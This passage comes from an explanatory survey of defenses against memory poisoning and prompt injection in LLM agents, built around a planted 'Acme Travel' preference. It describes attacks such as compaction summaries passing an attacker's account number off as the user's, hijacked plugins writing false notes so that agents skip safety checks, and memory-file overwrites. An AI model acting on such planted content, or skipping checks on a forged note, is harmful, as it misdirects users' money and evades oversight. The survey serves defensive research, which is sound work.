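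No attack succeeded against Louck's design in 192 trials of each attack type, which puts the true success rate for each type below about 2% under the test's conditions. This result is expected, because the test labels every entry correctly and the design blocks the agent from acting on untrusted entries that lack confirmation, so an attack could succeed only through a flaw in the software.

Further tests make such a flaw less likely. In tasks where the agent used tools over several turns, the design cut attack success from 61.7% to 0%. With Mem0, it cut success from 50.0% to 0%, because the labels sat in a separate record that Mem0's rewording couldn't change. It also stopped all 1,152 attempts with four published attacks, which succeeded 38.2% of the time against undefended agents.

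Louck also removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. Attacks succeeded as often without origin labels as with no defense. Without the confirmation rule, which lets untrusted information gain authority, attacks still failed, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

### When the label is wrong

All of these guarantees assume that the system labels each channel correctly. Xu and colleagues tested their own defense when this assumption fails. When 10% of the user-confirmation records were forged, about 9% of attacks succeeded. The defense treats unlabeled entries as untrusted, so when 20% of labels were missing, no attacks succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81.4%.

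Louck also tested attacks through compromised sources on three models. Attacks with one compromised source failed because the design requires two sources. With two independent compromised sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring three sources brought this back to zero. The rate was also zero when the two compromised sources shared a provider, if the system knew this and counted them as one.

These tests deliberately corrupted the labels, but some shipping products mislabel text in normal use. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied compaction, in which an agent summarizes a conversation that has become too long. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the software inserted the model's summary as a user message. Any text in the summary that came from documents or attackers then appears to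 come from the user.

To measure the consequences, the researchers used Progent, a system that derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request. In one test, the user gives the agent her landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which states a different account number as plain data. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent.

When Progent worked from the summary, it permitted a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), or in 59% of cases when a stronger model wrote the permissions. When Progent worked from the user's own two messages, it never permitted the payment. So the agent had the right account number all along, but the summary also included the wrong one and made both look equally trustworthy.

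The models that wrote the summaries were much better at flagging commands than statements. They marked injected instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely marked an account number that looked like ordinary data. A planted sentence about Acme would also look like ordinary data.

Fei and colleagues propose that the software attach a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival and carry the messages unchanged through compaction. The agent can still read the summary, but the permission system reads only the tagged messages. Under this arrangement, no attacker action succeeded in 40 attacked episodes in which the agent read the summary. Since October 15, 2026, the reviewer that checks actions in OpenAI's Codex has attributed compaction summaries to the assistant.

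Their study covers permissions within a session, not preferences stored for later ones, but an agent can carry the same mistake into later sessions. Claude Code, for instance, loads a project instruction file as a user message at the start of a session, and the agent may be able to edit that file.

### Acme Travel under origin labels

The next table applies Louck's rules to the planted preference. The labels are the ones a typical system would probably assign.

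| How the Acme entry came about | Likely label | Can it justify a booking without confirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| The user typed it | User | Yes |
| The agent read it on Acme's website | Untrusted | No |
| The agent read it in her employer's online travel policy | Untrusted | No |
| The user clicked a link that carried the prompt | User | Yes |
| The user pasted it from a newsletter | User | Yes |
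| The agent inferred it from past bookings | Agent | Unclear |

The rules work well for an entry from Acme's website. They also treat the employer's policy the same way, which is a problem, though a company could solve it by connecting its policy system as a trusted tool.

The clicked link is the most worrying case because the prompt arrives as the user's message, so the system would give Acme's words the same authority as her own. A more precise label could fix this, because the application knows when a link filled in the text. It may also know when the user pasted something, but that wouldn't show whether she agrees with it. Fei and colleagues count pasted text as the user's own.

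The last row is unclear because two of Louck's rules seem to conflict. Under the labeling rule, the agent's own notes can inform answers but not justify actions. Yet the procedure for approving actions blocks only values from untrusted entries, so it might allow a booking based on the agent's inference.

No outside source can confirm a preference, so where Louck's rules require confirmation, the user would have to approve the booking herself. Her approval covers only that booking, and the planted entry stays in memory with its untrusted label.

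Even a correctly labeled entry can influence what the agent says. Louck states that the guarantee doesn't cover biased answers, and that such bias remained high under every defense he tested. If the user asks for a good travel agency, the assistant may put Acme first because of the planted entry. It could say that the claim came from Acme's website, which would help if she reads the note. If she then says "book it", her reply would probably count as fresh approval, and the biased recommendation would have led to a booking without breaking any rule.

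The companies in Microsoft's study mostly wanted assistants to recommend them or treat them as an authority, so this gap matters more for planted preferences than for theft. A system could keep untrusted entries out of recommendations, but then the assistant couldn't use hotel reviews or train timetables it had saved from the web.

### Ranking entries by trust

Instead of blocking actions, a system can use origin labels to make untrusted entries less likely to reach the model. Karunanidhi's memory system, Aegis, adds a trust term to the score that decides which entries the agent retrieves. Leaving out three smaller terms, the score is

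score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

Trust is 0 for untrusted entries and 0.7 for ordinary internal ones, such as the user's conversations. If the smaller terms are equal, an untrusted entry ranks above an internal one only if its similarity to the question is higher by more than

margin = 0.7 × wₜ / wₛ

Aegis shipped with wₛ = 0.60 and wₜ = 0.15, which gives a margin of 0.175. In Karunanidhi's test with 360 false statements, the planted entries scored 0.32 higher on similarity than the genuine evidence, so the shipped setting had little chance of working. Lowering wₛ to 0.45 and raising wₜ to 0.35 gives a margin of 0.544, which is larger than that 0.32 difference.

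In an invented example, the genuine entry is internal and has a similarity of 0.50, while the planted entry is untrusted and has a similarity of 0.82.

| Setting | Score of the genuine entry | Score of the planted entry | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| wₜ = 0.15, wₛ = 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.492 | Planted |
| wₜ = 0.35, wₛ = 0.45 | 0.470 | 0.369 | Genuine |

The results fit this calculation. The agent answered 30.0% of questions correctly with no trust term and 31.7% with the shipped one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the higher weight it answered 47.5% correctly, still far below the 85.0% it reached before the attack.

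As a side effect, the higher weight turns a preference for trusted entries into something close to a ban on untrusted ones. Even an untrusted entry that matches the question perfectly, with a similarity of 1, scores only 0.45, which is below the 0.470 of the moderately similar internal entry in the example.

Karunanidhi tested this with two more collections of memories. In the first, almost a fifth of the entries were harmless but untrusted, and none of these contained an answer. The higher weight raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%. This collection favored the higher weight, which also removed many irrelevant entries that could have distracted the model.

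The second collection contained no planted entries, but the entries containing the answers were labeled untrusted. Without the trust term, the agent answered 85.8% of questions correctly. With the higher weight, accuracy fell to 4.2%, and the agent retrieved none of the evidence for any of the 120 questions. It mostly said that it didn't know.

Few real memories would be this extreme, but a personal assistant gets much of its useful information from outside, such as a departure time in an airline's email or an address on a hotel's website. Karunanidhi estimates that if a tenth of the evidence arrives this way, the agent would fail on about a tenth of the questions it could otherwise answer.

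Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work well in this kind of memory, but the experiment tested only two settings, so its support for that conclusion is limited. A margin just above 0.32 might stop the planted entries and still let some genuine outside evidence through. The higher weight also did not fully block untrusted entries in the original test, where planted entries still made up 8.8% of what the agent retrieved. The underlying problem is still real, because useful outside entries may have no larger similarity advantage than planted ones.

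Karunanidhi suggests a quota instead that would limit how many retrieved entries can be untrusted but still reserve some space for them. Nobody has tested this yet. A quota would stop an attacker from filling the model's context, but one retrieved entry is enough to carry a planted preference for Acme.

### Signing entries

A label is useful only if an attacker can't forge it or write to memory without one. Sharma's SMSR system addresses this by signing each entry. When an entry passes through the approved route, the server calculates a tag from a secret key K:

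tag = HMAC_K(content, session, time)

HMAC is a standard cryptographic function whose tags are practically impossible to forge without the key. The server checks an entry's tag before the agent uses the entry, and discards the entry if the tag doesn't match.

In 15 scenarios about company policy, attacks that wrote directly to the database succeeded 93% to 100% of the time without signing and never with it. Signing might also have stopped MemoryTrap, an attack in which an installation script overwrote Claude Code's memory files, if the script couldn't reach the signing key.

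But signing did nothing against entries that arrived through the approved route. When a legitimate user planted the false policy, the server signed it like any other entry, and attacks still succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. The same problem arises if an agent reads Acme's website and writes down the preference. Sharma's tag covers the content, session and time but not the channel, so it wouldn't record that the preference came from a web page. A developer could add the channel to the signed data. That would protect the origin label from later changes but wouldn't correct a label that was already wrong when it was signed.

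For signed attacks, Sharma relies on the majority vote over random samples of entries. In a test where the agent itself stored the attacker's claim, the vote reduced attack success from 65.3% to 5.3%. But with 20 retrieved entries, the guaranteed upper limit on attack success rises from 10.4% for one planted entry to 40.2% for two and 68.4% for three.

### Checking what the agent actually did

*Proof-of-Execution Memory*, from August 2026, tests signing against a hijacked plugin, whose false notes carry valid signatures. The plugin writes that the agent has already carried out a safety check, so that the agent skips it. With reworded notes, 99% of attacks succeeded on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and 44% on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, about the same rates as with no defense.

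The paper's solution is a separate ledger of the safety checks that the agent has actually performed. Only the trusted code that carries out actions can write to it. Each record names the step and its subject, such as the validation of a medical source, and includes a tag that depends on the previous record. Before the agent can skip a check because of a note in memory, the system looks for a matching record. If it finds none, or if someone has tampered with the ledger, the agent has to perform the check.

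This defense stopped all 300 attacks with reworded notes on each model, and it always let the agent skip a check that it had really completed. Always repeating the check would also stop every attack, but the agent could then never use its memory to save work.

The ledger protects only the decisions that developers connect to it, and only while the attacker doesn't have the key. Records can also become outdated. If a source passed validation last year and has changed since, the old record still lets the agent skip the check until the developer sets an expiry date.

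The approach works because the agent's own software can observe a safety check. It can't observe a preference in the same way, so the ledger could show that the agent booked with Acme, but not whether the user wanted this. If the application asked her to confirm a preference for Acme, the ledger could also record her confirmation and its date. A false note about her consent would then fail when compared with the ledger.

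## What it costs to block writes, hold them or ask the user

A gate that can't distinguish a planted preference for Acme Travel from a real one will sometimes flag the real one as suspicious. The harm to the user then depends on whether the gate rejects the entry, quarantines it, stores it with restricted use, gives it an expiry date, or asks the user about it.

### Five responses to a doubtful entry

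| Response | If the entry is planted | If the entry is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The agent never uses it | The agent doesn't learn it, and the user may not notice |
| Quarantine | It has no effect unless a reviewer releases it | The agent can't use it until someone reviews it |
| Restrict its use | It can bias answers but can't justify an action by itself | The user has to confirm actions that depend on it |
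| Let it expire | It works until the expiry date | The user has to repeat it |
| Ask the user | It gets in if she approves it carelessly | She loses time and may refuse it by mistake |

Rejection does the most damage when the entry is important and the user doesn't know it is missing. If the gate silently drops a user's penicillin allergy, she will assume the assistant takes it into account. Rejecting an update can be worse than rejecting a new fact, because the outdated entry stays in use. Telling the user that the information wasn't saved would reduce this harm. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes Claude doing this for topics it never stores, such as government ID numbers.

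The gate may also have to reject the same entry more than once. If a system builds memory from old chats in the background, an entry rejected today could come up again the next time the system reads the same chat. OpenAI's help page advises users who want to remove a saved memory to also delete the chat where they first shared the information and any other source that contains it.

Quarantine is easier to reverse than rejection, but someone has to review the held entries. A company may have security staff for this, but a private user has to do it herself. If she never does, quarantine has the same effect as silent rejection.

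Restricting an entry's use, as Louck's approval rule does, burdens the user little if she books two trips a year, but more if the agent orders her groceries every week. Ranking doubtful entries lower is a softer restriction, but it can keep useful outside information from reaching the model.

Expiry suits facts that have a natural end. OpenAI's example is a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July, which ChatGPT's newer memory system rewrites in the past tense after the trip. Preferences rarely have an end date. With a 90-day limit, a user who travels twice a year would lose her real preference for Acme before every trip, while a planted preference for a brand of coffee could affect a dozen weekly orders before it expired. Renewing entries whenever the agent uses them would preserve a planted coffee preference as well as a real one.

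### Four defenses on ordinary conversations

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the drawbacks of defenses when nobody is attacking. It used LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations with questions about them. An agent using Mem0 for memory processed the first 150 turns of five conversations and then answered 255 questions. Bhowmik ran each setup three times, using the same small Gemini model for the agent and any defenses that needed a model.

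| Defense | What it blocked | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight text patterns for injections | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 points | 0% |
| Origin check | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 points | 0% |
| Anomaly detection by a language model | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
| Filter at retrieval, also a language model | 169 of 7,650 memories (2.2%) | +0.6 points | 3.0% |
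| All four together | 9 turns and 101 memories | +4.7 points | 4.5% |

The nine blocked turns were the same three turns in each of the three runs, so the 0.4% comes from 3 turns out of 750. Bhowmik doesn't count the 4.7-point gain as a benefit. Blocking a turn changes the memories the system extracts afterwards, and such differences can move accuracy by several points on their own. Even with the origin check, which never blocked anything, accuracy on one conversation rose by 9 points.

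The filter at retrieval interfered much more often, withholding at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. It judged each memory without the user's question or the turn the memory came from, and it judged the same memory again each time the agent retrieved it. An annotator who didn't know how the answers had turned out reviewed 50 of the withheld memories. The content justified withholding only 2 of them, and Bhowmik decided both cases after the annotator was unsure. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question. In 3 of those 26 cases, the undefended agent answered correctly and the filtered agent did not.

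Overall, though, the filter caused no detectable loss of accuracy. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8. The agent retrieved ten memories per question, so it could often answer correctly without one of them. Still, average accuracy measures harm to one person poorly, since losing a single note about an allergy could matter more than losing a hundred remarks about hobbies.

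The study included no attacks, so it doesn't measure how much protection the extra 4.5% of tokens would provide. The two defenses that added no overhead did so because they were never triggered. LoCoMo's turns have no record of their origin, and the software treated them all as the user's own, so the origin check had nothing to block. The study also used only five conversations and one small model, which is a narrow basis for estimating false alarms.

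An earlier version of the study reported that the filter lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that the filtered agent had run on a different model from the undefended one, and that the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points.

### Stricter saving rules for an office assistant

*When Agents Remember Too Much* measured protection and usefulness together. The researchers gave five memory systems a simulated work week of 32 emails and calendar events. They then ran the GhostWriter attack in 16 scenarios, delivered by email or calendar invitation. Without a defense, GhostWriter plants its entries about 98% of the time.

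The defense has three alternative saving policies. The results below are for politely worded attacks, which were the hardest to detect.

| Policy | How a language model judges the entry | Planted entries admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | One yes-or-no decision about future usefulness | About 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 97% with GPT-5.4-mini, nearly all with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Medium | Scores for origin, trust, type and usefulness | 70–84% with Gemini, as low as 71% with GPT-5.4-mini, little change with DeepSeek |
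| Strict | A seven-point checklist, then a second model that looks for signs of manipulation | 15% on average with these three models, 77% with Llama 3.1 8B |

Adding a screen at retrieval to the strict policy reduced the whole attack's success rate to below 12% on average with the three stronger models and to 20% with Llama.

The agents lost little usefulness. The researchers asked them to recall events from the work week, including events that had changed, and carry out tasks based on them. For one memory system, A-Mem, they scored each answer against a reference answer using F1, which runs from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini, the strict policy or the retrieval screen lowered this score by 0.01 to 0.04, and DeepSeek lost very little. Llama lost more because it rejected many legitimate entries. Another memory system, ExpeL, tended to do worse under stricter policies.

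These results may not extend to preferences, because the test mostly concerned meetings, deadlines and contacts. The medium policy calculates

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

and rejects an entry if the result is 0.6 or more. Preferences have a type score of 0.5, so their vulnerability can't exceed 0.5, even if the source is unknown. The policy also requires

0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × trust > 0.4

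A planted preference for Acme with middling scores of 0.5 for both would reach 0.5 and get in.

The strict policy could make the opposite mistake and reject the user's real preferences along with Acme's. Its checklist gives an entry 1.0 for vulnerability if it has no potential for harm and 0.0 if it could change the agent's behavior, and rejects anything below 0.6. Preferences are supposed to change the agent's behavior, so a model that applied the checklist literally would reject both kinds. A test about meetings would be unlikely to reveal this.

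The researchers chose the weights by intuition, and their attackers didn't know about the defense, so the protection could also be weaker in practice.

### Why the user's answer is good evidence

The user knows her own preferences best. If the assistant asks whether it should remember that she prefers Acme, she can tell it whether that's true, even when the entry's text, statistics and origin label can't settle the question. Her answer is less useful for facts, because she may not know whether a supplier's new account number is right.

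The software also has to make sure that the user's answer is a response to the question it asked. One class of attack in MPBench plants a command that takes effect when the user says an ordinary "yes" to something else. A separate confirmation button, displayed with the memory entry, is harder to misuse than a "yes" in the conversation.

Her answer also depends on how much attention she pays. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

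### How carefully people read approval prompts

Most measurements of the effects of blocking, holding or asking cover agents' actions, such as running a command, rather than memory writes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

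Fatigue made the testers more likely to miss the danger, but most missed it even at the start. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic published the result to support replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

That check has no similar advantage with a planted preference. A model that understands code can recognize a dangerous command, but only the user knows whether she likes Acme. People may also pay more attention to questions about what they want. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though many of them may want a different plan.

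Users can also turn off the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effect clear, for example because it showed a routine-looking command that ran a hidden script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust.

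### What the prompt shows

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much a prompt's content matters. Three of the four authors also wrote CAPTURE. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of them unsafe. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, and each group used a different prompt. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send her auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices.

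| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests with the last prompt as with the first, but they took twice as long and refused more legitimate requests. It is uncertain whether organizing the facts helped beyond adding them. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the last prompt than with the one before it, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

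For a memory write, the equivalent would be the entry's exact text, its source and what it will change. A prompt for the Acme entry could include the sentence, the name of the web page it came from, and a note that the assistant will suggest Acme first and may book with it. The software should take the source from the entry's origin label. If the write came from a link the user clicked, the label might wrongly list her as the source, but she could still notice that she never wrote the sentence.

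The prompt could also let her edit the entry. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveys approval mechanisms, describes interfaces that let users approve, edit or reject. By editing the entry, she could limit a real preference for Acme to work trips.

### How assistants report memory changes now

Current assistants mostly tell users about a memory after saving it, if they tell them at all:

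- **Microsoft 365 Copilot.** When the user asks it to remember something, Microsoft shows a "Memory updated" notice once the entry is in memory.
- **Claude.** The user sees a notice each time Claude saves something on a sensitive topic, provided that she has turned on memory for such topics.
- **ChatGPT.** The user can read a summary of what it remembers, and a "Sources" list may appear under an answer that used personal context. OpenAI warns that both can be incomplete.

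A notice can lead the user to delete a planted entry, but the entry stays if she ignores it. With a confirmation prompt, the system can wait to save an entry until she responds.

Asking the user about every memory write might be less of a burden than asking about every command. Dash, Wu and colleagues studied the ChatGPT memories of 65 people who had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days, and each person had about 32 memories on average. At 16 to 33 seconds per decision, reviewing them all would have taken each person about 9 to 17 minutes.

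Those were separate entries, but ChatGPT's newer memory continually revises a broader summary, so there may be no single write to approve. Microsoft says memory events usually happen apart from the user's interactions with the assistant, so an approval prompt could arrive after she has forgotten the conversation behind it.

### Asking only about money, access and outgoing data

A gate could ask the user only about entries that affect payments, access to accounts, or data leaving her control. This would interrupt her less and focus her attention on the entries that can do the most harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly argues for extra confirmation when an action is hard to undo.

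But people don't necessarily answer more carefully when they get fewer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions. One group decided on every action. The other group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

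| | Decided on every action | Set rules by consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 66.8% |
| Excessive actions blocked in total | 59.6% | 39.6% |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked for. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that the system had already screened the requests. The comparison is weakened because Yan assigned some later participants directly to the group with rules, and some people may have welcomed an unrequested action, such as buying $12 travel insurance. Still, the result offers little evidence that people will read prompts more closely when there are fewer of them.

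Whether to ask also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Let p be the probability that a doubtful entry is planted and H the harm if the agent stores it, measured in units of what the user loses when the gate rejects a genuine entry. Let c be the cost of a prompt, a the share of planted entries she approves, and r the share of genuine entries she refuses. The expected costs are

store: pH

reject: 1 − p

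ask: c + paH + (1 − p)r

In the next table, p is 10%, and the penalty for asking the user is 0.05 with a short prompt and 0.10 with a detailed one. These numbers are invented, but the approval rates come from the shortest and the most informative prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested.

| Harm of a planted entry | Store | Reject | Ask with a short prompt | Ask with a detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
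| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 0.90 | 2.88 | 1.44 |

Asking the user is the best choice only in the middle row. When the harm is very large, rejecting the entry is better, because the user would still approve about a quarter of the planted entries. Real users may approve more, since half of the requests in that study were unsafe and people who rarely see an attack are probably less alert. For a payment rule, it may therefore be safer both to restrict the entry's use and to have the user confirm each payment.

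Asking only about consequential entries also leaves recommendations unprotected, which most companies in Microsoft's study wanted to influence. If an attacker splits an instruction between two entries, the gate may flag only one for the user. The gate would also have to identify the consequential entries. When Yan had a language model sort software tools by what they could do, a simulated "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped, even though nobody was trying to mislead the model.

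An entry's consequences can also change after the write. If the user connects a payment card six months later, an Acme preference that the gate stored without asking can start to influence how the agent spends her money. To prevent this, the system would have to recheck stored entries whenever the agent gains a new ability.
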